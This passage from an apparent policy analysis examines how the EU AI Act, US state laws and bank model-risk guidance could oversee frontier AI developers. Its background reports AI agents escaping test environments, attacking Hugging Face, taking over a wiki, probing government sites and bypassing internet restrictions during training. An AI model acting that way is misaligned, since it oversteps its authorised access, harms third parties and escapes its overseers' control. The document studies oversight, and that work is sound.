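Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, disagree with the Commission and say current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Benifei also told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. His examples included restricting and recalling models on the EU market, so this may be compatible with his view that the rules don't cover earlier phases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the rules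 apply to models that escape from testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, took a middle position, arguing that companies had to report the Hugging Face incident but may not have to report future ones.

The exemption covers only activity before a model's release, so OpenAI could hardly rely on it for Sol. Anthropic could not rely on it for Opus 4.7 either, if the tests took place after the model's release. When a company tests a model before releasing it, the Commission can examine the model's development after release. The company must have assessed the model's risks by then, and an escape during testing is strong evidence about them.

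An internal research model that never reaches the market is the hardest case. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A court might well reject that argument, because it would leave little of the research exemption. The Commission could also argue that escaped agents act in the real world, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned trial better than an accident.

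OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more than the Act clearly requires. The Code's post-market monitoring begins only when a company places a model on the market, but Measure 1.2 requires risk assessment throughout the model's life, and Commitment 9 covers serious incidents over the same period. A signatory that did not report a serious breach by an unreleased model could break its promise without risking a fine, because the Commission can punish only infringements of the Act.

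Even where the Act applies, the Article 93 power to restrict or withdraw a model would do little about a test inside a company's own data centre. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut the model down and was now using another. He wanted regulators to clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as restricting internet access until the company fixes the safety problem. Such restrictions would address the danger better than a sales ban.

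It is also unclear whether people harmed by a test could hold the provider responsible. The EU shelved planned AI liability rules that would have made this easier. Gori noted that under the existing Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether that defence should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

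### The reporting deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code sets precise deadlines, which run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
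| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must report the harm if it reasonably suspects that its model caused it. The initial report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The analysis of the root cause can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

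The Hugging Face attack was a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI became aware of its agents' involvement on 20 July, its initial report was due by 25 July. If the incident was still unresolved, the first update was due no later than 22 August, four days before OpenAI published its technical report. The initial report was due earlier, by 21 July, if anyone at OpenAI recognised the company's agents when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

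OpenAI told the Commission in time, at least informally. On 31 July, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public before 23 July, so it first contacted the Commission within the five-day deadline. But a private briefing may not contain everything an initial report must cover.

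Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in November that the companies had filed incident reports, but gave no dates in the interview, published in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic met the deadline for a formal report. Anthropic's five days began only when its staff realised what had happened, and some of the breaches may have been months old by then.

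The Commission would find it harder to fine a company for reporting late than these deadlines suggest, because it would have to rely on the Act, which sets no deadline in days. The Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, which are much the same as the harms in the table but do not include a cybersecurity breach. A company could therefore argue that the Act did not require it to report an intrusion that the victim quickly contained, because the intrusion caused no serious harm to property.

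Measure 9.3 is also a poor fit for incidents that cause no clear harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any category. OpenAI treated the case as misalignment, meaning its agents had behaved in ways it did not intend, and called for a standard for reporting such cases. It later filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about their planned measures.

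The missing date matters because Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September. If taking over the site counted as serious harm to property, OpenAI may have missed the 15-day deadline for reporting it. Otherwise, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Soares said the Act required a report. Euractiv was more cautious, noting that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. That caution is justified unless the Commission shows that the incident caused one of the listed harms.

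The Code partly covers harmless incidents in another way, since a near miss can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report. Agents that communicate without permission for two months are relevant to the risk of loss of control, even if they cause no damage. But an internal model may have no Model Report to update.

All the deadlines depend on the company noticing the incident, so a company that monitors its tests poorly has longer before it must report. This is a good reason to extend monitoring duties to internal tests. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the takeover of the wiki, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

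### What the AI Office asked in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. This is the best-supported date. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn message that Virkkunen posted that weekend. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* covers the 1 September press briefing where the Commission discussed the requests, but it does not give a sending date.

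The law firm distinguished two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other concerned safety and security and went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models. Press reports often use "more than 30" for both sets together, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. The Commission did not publish a list, but La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

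The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats;
- how they have used outside experts to test their models;
- how they monitor models that are already on the market.

Continuous monitoring was therefore among the AI Office's first concerns. None of these accounts mentions the office asking about interpretability or about a company's technical means of withdrawing a model.

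Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act requires both outside testing and post-market monitoring. That oversimplifies the position on outside testing, which only the Code expressly requires. It is still reasonable to ask signatories about outside testing, since they have promised to use outside evaluators and should be able to explain any exemption they relied on.

Accounts of the requests' legal force also differ. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but can be fined for giving a misleading answer. According to the law firm on Mondaq, the amended AI Act makes the same distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

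Article 91, which covers models, does not make that distinction. It requires the provider to supply the information requested, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen said before August that requests for information "will become mandatory" once the new powers took effect. A request under Article 91 is therefore binding, even if it is called "simple" in the letter. A company could safely ignore a request only if it rested on a different legal basis, and every request must state its legal basis.

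Even a binding request is a preliminary step before a possible investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) noted. It is not an accusation. The companies replied, and in November the AI Office was still analysing their answers.

### The further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. The Commission also wanted to know which models were involved. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the Commission contacted the companies in October. Virkkunen's date for the November questions is more reliable, but the Commission may have contacted the companies more than once.

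The AI Office had to ask the companies for the number of incidents, which suggests that they had not reported every one. They may not have known about some incidents or may have judged them too minor to report. Virkkunen said the Commission had received reports but lacked an overall picture, and that other companies had also had incidents. The AI Office would learn more if it sent the same questions to every provider of a model with systemic risk.

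KultureGeek, a French technology site, reported that the two companies replied on 24 November and that the Commission had also asked how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. This may be the most useful question, because a company that still assesses the risks of its tests the same way has probably learned little.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Euronews had described the EU as "investigating" the companies in October, which was only loosely true. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines by then.

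Formal proceedings would give the companies more protection. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's July regulation lets a provider see the file and comment in writing on preliminary findings. These rights matter because a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, but they also make a quick decision less likely. The companies would probably dispute that the Act applies to internal testing, so the first case could settle whether it does, which the text leaves open.

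### From questions to an evaluation

The AI Office's next step could be its own evaluation under Article 92, which is open to it in a systemic-risk investigation even if the company has answered every question fully. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office consults the Board of member-state representatives.
2. The Commission sends the provider a request for access, with its reasons and a deadline.
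3. Officials or independent experts test the model.
4. The Commission uses the results to decide whether to request safeguards, open proceedings or take no further action.

An evaluation could measure how often a model tries to leave a test environment and how often the company's monitoring catches it. It could not reconstruct what the agents did in July. Officials would need the logs for that, and they can request them under Article 91. OpenAI did not provide these logs when it answered questions from two members of the US Congress, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI would find it harder to refuse the Commission, at least where the Act applies. For an internal research model, OpenAI could dispute both the request for logs and the Commission's right to test the model.

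Until August, the Commission depended largely on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to an agreement. According to La Gazette France, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test Mythos only after months of negotiations.

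Article 92 gives the Commission a legal right to access, but it cannot override an American export ban. An order like the June directive on Fable 5, which barred foreign nationals, would exclude most EU officials. A company that refused the Commission access because of such an order would have a strong defence against a fine, since obeying its own government would hardly be negligent. An EU official told AFP that difficulties over access could arise again.

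The AI Office also needs people and equipment. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' accounts of their models. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while AFP later put the total at around 125. Benifei considers these numbers far too low.

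A rough calculation supports him if the aim is to check every leading model. Suppose ten of the 40 safety staff only evaluated models, in two teams of five. If each evaluation covered one risk and took 20 business days, the period the Code considers appropriate for most outside tests, the two teams could complete about 22 evaluations a year. Testing one model from each of eight large providers for the Code's four compulsory risks would require 32 evaluations. The AI Office could carry out targeted evaluations, but it could not repeat all the companies' own testing.

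Investigating an incident could take even more work. One person spending a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files that METR counted would need about 146 eight-hour days. Software could sort most of them, but people would still have to check the important ones and compare them with the company's account.

Independent experts could fill some of the gap, but the Commission would draw on the same small group of specialists that companies hire. Irregular, for example, could not credibly evaluate Anthropic's handling of tests that Irregular itself had misconfigured. The AI Office should therefore check its experts' recent clients as carefully as their skills.

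### Pauses that no regulator ordered

While the Commission was requesting information, the companies took stronger measures on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

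On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the use of those models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the probing of US government sites. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

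These decisions make it harder to argue that a duty to stop would be impractical, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work within weeks of an incident. But each company chose what to pause and for how long. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Without a measurable condition, the AI Office cannot check whether OpenAI resumed too early.

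The pauses may also have been less voluntary than they appeared. If OpenAI paused because a model had failed the criteria in its own Framework, Measure 4.2 already required it to stop. If the model had met the criteria and OpenAI still thought continuing was too dangerous, the criteria were probably too loose. The AI Office should ask OpenAI which was the case.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a risky model off the market but could leave the AI Office with less information. If OpenAI never releases the model, it might never have to write a Model Report, even if staff keep using the model internally. The AI Office could still request information under Article 91, although OpenAI might reply that the Act does not cover unreleased models.

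OpenAI told the two members of Congress on 2 September that it was building automated shutdown for AI systems and eventually aimed to stop severe problems without human intervention. That could be much faster than paging an employee, and it would help most during internal tests, where the July attack began. But it is OpenAI's own project, and no EU rule sets a deadline for it to work or requires OpenAI to let an outsider test it.

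## US state AI laws, the EU disinformation code and bank model-risk guidance

OpenAI wrote its own promise of automated shutdown and can drop it at any time. Most AI safety commitments are like this, but lawmakers and regulators have given some company promises, and even some regulatory advice, some force. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that hold large AI developers to their own published safety frameworks. The EU made a voluntary code on disinformation subject to compulsory yearly audits. For fifteen years, US bank supervisors used a guidance letter to get banks to test and monitor their financial models.

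### Frameworks that a state can enforce

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and update it every year.

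The EU Code requires a similar document, and a company could probably use much of the same text for both, but the consequences of ignoring it differ. Under SB 53, a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework is itself a violation, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each one.

Suppose a company's published framework promises that outsiders will test every new model's hacking abilities before release, and the company skips the test for one model. In California, the Attorney General would need to show only that the company made the promise and that no test took place. The European Commission would also have to show that skipping the test infringed the AI Act.

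SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework. The EU's rule is weaker, because its penalty for misleading information seems to apply only when the Commission has formally requested that information.

California's law also covers models that companies use only internally, whose status under the AI Act is disputed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* provides a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. The drawback is that a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold, although a company could hardly assess the risk of a worse incident without considering it.

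New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that this version replaced much of the original text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

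New York differs more in how it enforces them. It is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can write detailed rules and shares enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. An office that deals with the same few companies every year should get better at spotting a weak framework than a prosecutor who looks at one only after a complaint.

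New York's fines are small. The legislature originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reported that the governor had announced maximums of $1 million and $3 million instead. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015%, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. Fines for several violations could add up, but a company of that size would probably worry more about a public lawsuit in which the state obtained its internal emails.

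### The audit that Illinois added

Akerman, a law firm, argues that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Earlier Californian proposals included third-party audits and a kill switch, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law has neither. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* described the New York law as requiring an annual independent audit with a published summary, but the final amendments removed that requirement.

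Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes "a significant step further" than the other two laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with their own framework. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, the law applies to any developer that develops, deploys or operates a covered model at least partly in Illinois.

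The framework must cover catastrophic-risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and risks from internal use. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028. Illinois has a separate maximum penalty for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

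Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees the audit as part of a wider move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. How much it verifies depends on how the developer words its promises. Suppose a framework contained these three sentences:

| Sentence in the framework | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| "We test every model for hacking ability before release." | Whether a test record exists for each model and predates its release |
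| "We page an engineer within 30 minutes of a severe alert." | How long each page took, and how many were late |
| "We may consider pausing development if risks become severe." | Nothing, because no conduct would break the promise |

An honest auditor could therefore certify full compliance with a very weak framework. This kind of audit would not raise the low scores that SaferAI gave companies' frameworks. Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a weakness, because investors who dislike what a company discloses can sell their shares, while most people exposed to a dangerous model never chose to use it.

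The audit also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a yearly check would reveal any precise deadline they missed. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, since journalists and competitors can see when a company weakens one, but companies had already weakened promises in public before anyone audited them.

Two California bills proposed ways to oversee the people who audit AI. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and early versions offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage companies to seek scrutiny, though some would look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct by them, and rules to keep them independent of the companies they check. With a register, a regulator could see who was doing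 the audits and remove those who did them badly, though registration would not make auditors competent.

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company could give the commitment on outside auditors legal force by adding it to its Californian framework, since the state can enforce the commitments in that framework. A signatory that intends to honor the accord would lose little by doing so.

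Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers deploy the same models everywhere. That standard will last only if the federal government does not override the state laws. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump issued an executive order seeking to take control of AI regulation from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). The Illinois audits are the most vulnerable to federal override, because they do not start until 2028.

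The EU could not copy this model by amending the Code, because only legislation can make breaking a framework a violation in itself. The Commission could still check companies' promises the same way, by comparing each one with dated records and asking companies to rewrite any that cannot be checked.

### The disinformation code and its audits

The EU has already strengthened one voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which began in 2018 as self-regulation by online platforms and advertisers. The June 2022 version had 44 commitments, such as cutting off advertising revenue for disinformation, labelling political advertising, giving researchers access to data and working with fact-checkers. Signatories chose which to accept.

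Signatories could also leave the code without penalty, as Twitter, now X, did in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the responsible EU commissioner, replied that the company's obligations remained, meaning those under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest services to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate.

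In February 2025, the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July 2025. Signing it is still voluntary. But Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering their commitments under codes of conduct as well as their legal duties. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

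The conversion therefore made the yearly audit compulsory but left the commitments voluntary. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the DSA only lets the Commission and the board "invite" them to take the necessary action. To impose a fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, the Commission must show a breach of the DSA itself. A bad audit would help it do so, because the Commission treats the code as a benchmark for whether a platform has mitigated the risk of disinformation. The Code for AI models has the same relationship to Article 55, but without the yearly audit.

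Platforms responded by reducing their commitments before the audits could begin. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, found that the largest platforms kept 31% fewer commitments in early 2025 than they had accepted in 2022. Fact-checking commitments fell the most, and some platforms also dropped commitments on political advertising.

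This is the best evidence that a company will drop some of its promises when it learns that someone will check them. It isn't conclusive, because the political climate changed at the same time. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme that January for reasons that had little to do with European auditors. The order of events is still a concern for anyone who wants to strengthen a voluntary code, because a long notice period also gives companies time to withdraw.

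An audit year that ended in the summer of 2025 could include at most a few weeks under the converted code, so only audits completed in the second half of 2026 could cover a full year. A clean report in 2026 may also reflect less effort by a platform than a mixed report would have in 2022, because an auditor cannot fault a platform for neglecting fact-checkers if it no longer promises to work with them.

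X left the EU disinformation code altogether, so no auditor measures it against the code, but the Commission still fined it €120 million under the DSA in December 2025 for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertisement archive and obstructing researchers. These breached the DSA's own rules, so the Commission did not need the code. Leaving a voluntary code achieves little when the law states a company's duties precisely. The AI Act's duties to evaluate models and mitigate systemic risk are much vaguer, so a company outside the AI Code of Practice has more room to argue about what they mean.

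Signatories of the Code for AI models accept whole chapters, as xAI did, which makes it harder for them to drop a single commitment. A retreat like Google's would happen inside a company's Framework, where the company can replace a firm promise with a softer one and remain a signatory. Annual audits would need new legislation, because the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 37 of the DSA.

### How a guidance letter came to bind banks

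Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value securities and estimate how much a portfolio could lose. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on such models. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number.

The guidance applied to models of every size, with more rigour for those that mattered most. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked banks to validate a model in three ways:

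- **Conceptual soundness.** The bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and whether research and sound practice support them.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Once the model is in use, the bank checks that it still works as intended when products, customers or markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares what the model predicted with what happened.

The full text of the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is more demanding than this summary suggests. It asked banks to review every model at least once a year and to track how often staff overrule a model, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs repair. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject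 the model.

Outcomes analysis works well in banking because banks soon see the actual results. Suppose a bank's model estimates each day a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank should expect about 2.5 larger losses. If the model is right and the days are independent, five or more will occur in about 11% of years, so five is a reason to look more closely. Ten or more will occur in about one year in 4,000, so ten is strong evidence that the model is wrong, and the bank can reach that conclusion without understanding the model's internals.

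The guidance relied on what it called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need incentives to find faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to make others act. Influence is easy to neglect, as when OpenAI's evaluation continued despite an early alert.

This guidance was legally only advice, and the Federal Reserve maintained that such letters bound nobody. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, nevertheless concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review new rules before they take effect. GAO accepted that the letter was non-binding but found that it substantially affected banks. *If It Walks Like a Duck* accused the bank regulators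 of issuing regulations "masquerading" as guidance, thereby avoiding public comment and cost-benefit analysis.

The critics' complaint about the process had merit, and it also explains why the letter worked. The Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest institutions. A bank that ignored the letter would have to explain itself to examiners who would return the next week and could treat its conduct as an "unsafe or unsound" practice. That standard is in the banking statutes, and breaching it has serious consequences.

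In 2012, one of JPMorgan Chase's offices was running a derivatives strategy that broke the bank's own risk limits. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), the bank then introduced a new model that significantly lowered the measured risk, but kept the limits it had set under the old model. The office could so keep adding risk while no longer exceeding those limits. The strategy lost more than $6 billion.

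An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it replaced its hacking test with a harder one but kept the same score as its danger threshold. The model would appear safer without having changed. This case alone makes it easy to justify a rule that companies must recalibrate their thresholds whenever they change their tests.

The OCC's order made the guidance binding on one company, JPMorgan, which consented without admitting or denying the findings. The bank had 90 days to submit a plan for controlling its market-risk and pricing models, and the order explicitly required the plan to ensure compliance with the 2011 guidance. The bank had to stop the inappropriate use of unapproved models and give its reviewers explicit authority to challenge developers. Once the OCC had cleared the plan, the bank could not depart from it significantly without the OCC's agreement. It also had to report progress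 every quarter.

In September 2013, the OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million for unsafe and unsound practices, including inadequate development and implementation of models (OCC, 2013). Fines from the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the British regulator brought the total to about $920 million. The case shows how a regulator can use advice after a failure, both as a standard for judging what went wrong and as the text of a binding order. It does not prove that the guidance prevented many failures. The guidance was already a year old when the losses mounted, and examiners had not overlooked JPMorgan.

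### The replacement of April 2026

The 2011 guidance is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's version, and the agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued a shorter, looser text.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
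| How often to check a model | Review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Status | All banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | No enforceable standards |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside its scope |

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the three kinds of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but it states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This removes much of the pressure that made the old letter effective. Examiners can no longer intervene simply because a bank has skipped a recommended check, though a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of models.

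The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the revised guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they planned to ask for information about how banks use them. So officials with fifteen years' experience of supervising models were unwilling to extend even non-binding principles to the kind of model the Code covers. Rapid change is a poor argument for having no rules, though it does support reviewing them often.

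The new guidance also suggests that, where it is impractical to evaluate a model's theory, a bank may assess conceptual soundness by other means, such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". This is a useful precedent for treating interpretability as evidence, although it is only an example in non-binding guidance that excludes language models. A credit model may have a few dozen inputs, and somebody can usually explain why each one is there, but nobody chose the features inside a language model. A test of a language model's conceptual soundness would therefore have to rely on the less mature methods that Anthropic and others are still developing.

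Outcomes analysis is also harder to transfer. A bank model has a stated purpose and produces numbers that the bank can compare with later events, whereas a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the harms that matter most are rare or hard to observe. But some of a developer's claims resemble forecasts, such as the date by which it expects to reach its next risk tier, or the share of dangerous requests it expects its filters to stop. The AI Office could compare those claims with what later happened, as a bank examiner would.

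Supervision is the largest difference between banking and AI. The AI Office has a small safety staff for the whole industry and nobody stationed permanently inside a developer. A bank also has its own reason to care about bad models, because it usually bears the losses, as JPMorgan did. An AI developer's failure can instead harm another company, as happened to Hugging Face when OpenAI's test went wrong.

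The binding commitments that a provider can make in a structured dialogue with the Commission are roughly equivalent to the JPMorgan order. The Commission could use the Code as its checklist in that dialogue, as the OCC used its guidance, and turn a vague promise into a dated commitment with regular progress reports. But it needs grounds for requesting a measure before it can open a dialogue about systemic risk, and gathering those grounds takes close supervision, which it does not yet have the staff to provide.

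## How the three demands could be written as enforceable clauses

The AI Office has a small safety staff, so it can enforce a new duty only if checking compliance takes little work. Critics have phrased the demands for interpretability, monitoring and control too loosely to be checked that easily. Turning them into clauses requires choosing a legal instrument and then specifying exactly what a company must do.

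### Routes for a new duty

| Route | Whom it binds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance on the present Code | Nobody directly, though a signatory that ignores it should expect questions | It can interpret a duty but not create one |
| A revised Code | Companies that sign the new version | Any company may refuse |
| A harmonised standard | Nobody, but companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity | Standards take years to write |
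| Common rules from the Commission | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | The AI Office must first find the Code inadequate, and the rules may not go beyond Article 55 |
| An amendment of the AI Act | Whomever the lawmakers choose | Parliament and the member states must agree |

Guidance is the quickest route, and the AI Office already uses it. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it said that analysing how people use a model can be part of monitoring under Measure 3.5 and feeds into the assessment of systemic risk. "Marginal-risk" clauses let a company accept a risk because other models already pose it. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the office limited their use to exceptional circumstances and requires strict proof.

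In October, DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, published a longer example, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It uses the wording, context and purpose of the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk to interpret that commitment. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. Similar work on Measure 3.5 could set out what "appropriate" monitoring means for a model that the company hosts itself. Campos expected the AI Office to update its view of the state of the art periodically. He thought a good new method had a substantial chance of becoming something the office asks for within 8 to 12 months.

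But guidance cannot add duties to the text it interprets. The AI Office could reasonably say that a feedback form alone is not "appropriate" monitoring, but it could not oblige signatories to publish interpretability research, because the final Code contains no such duty.

That would take a revised Code. The Act asks the AI Office to encourage revisions where appropriate but sets no timetable, and the Commission has shown little urgency. In October 2026 Virkkunen said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She cited the scientific panel of 60 experts and the Commission's advice to companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for it. She was defending the law against critics, so her remarks do not rule out a revision.

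Harmonised standards look further off. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because the standards for them were not ready. Standards for general-purpose models would have to cover a less settled subject. They could build on a technical specification for continuous auditing that Paul and Nandy mention, from ETSI, a European standards body. However, it is not a harmonised standard and defines no triggers specific to language models.

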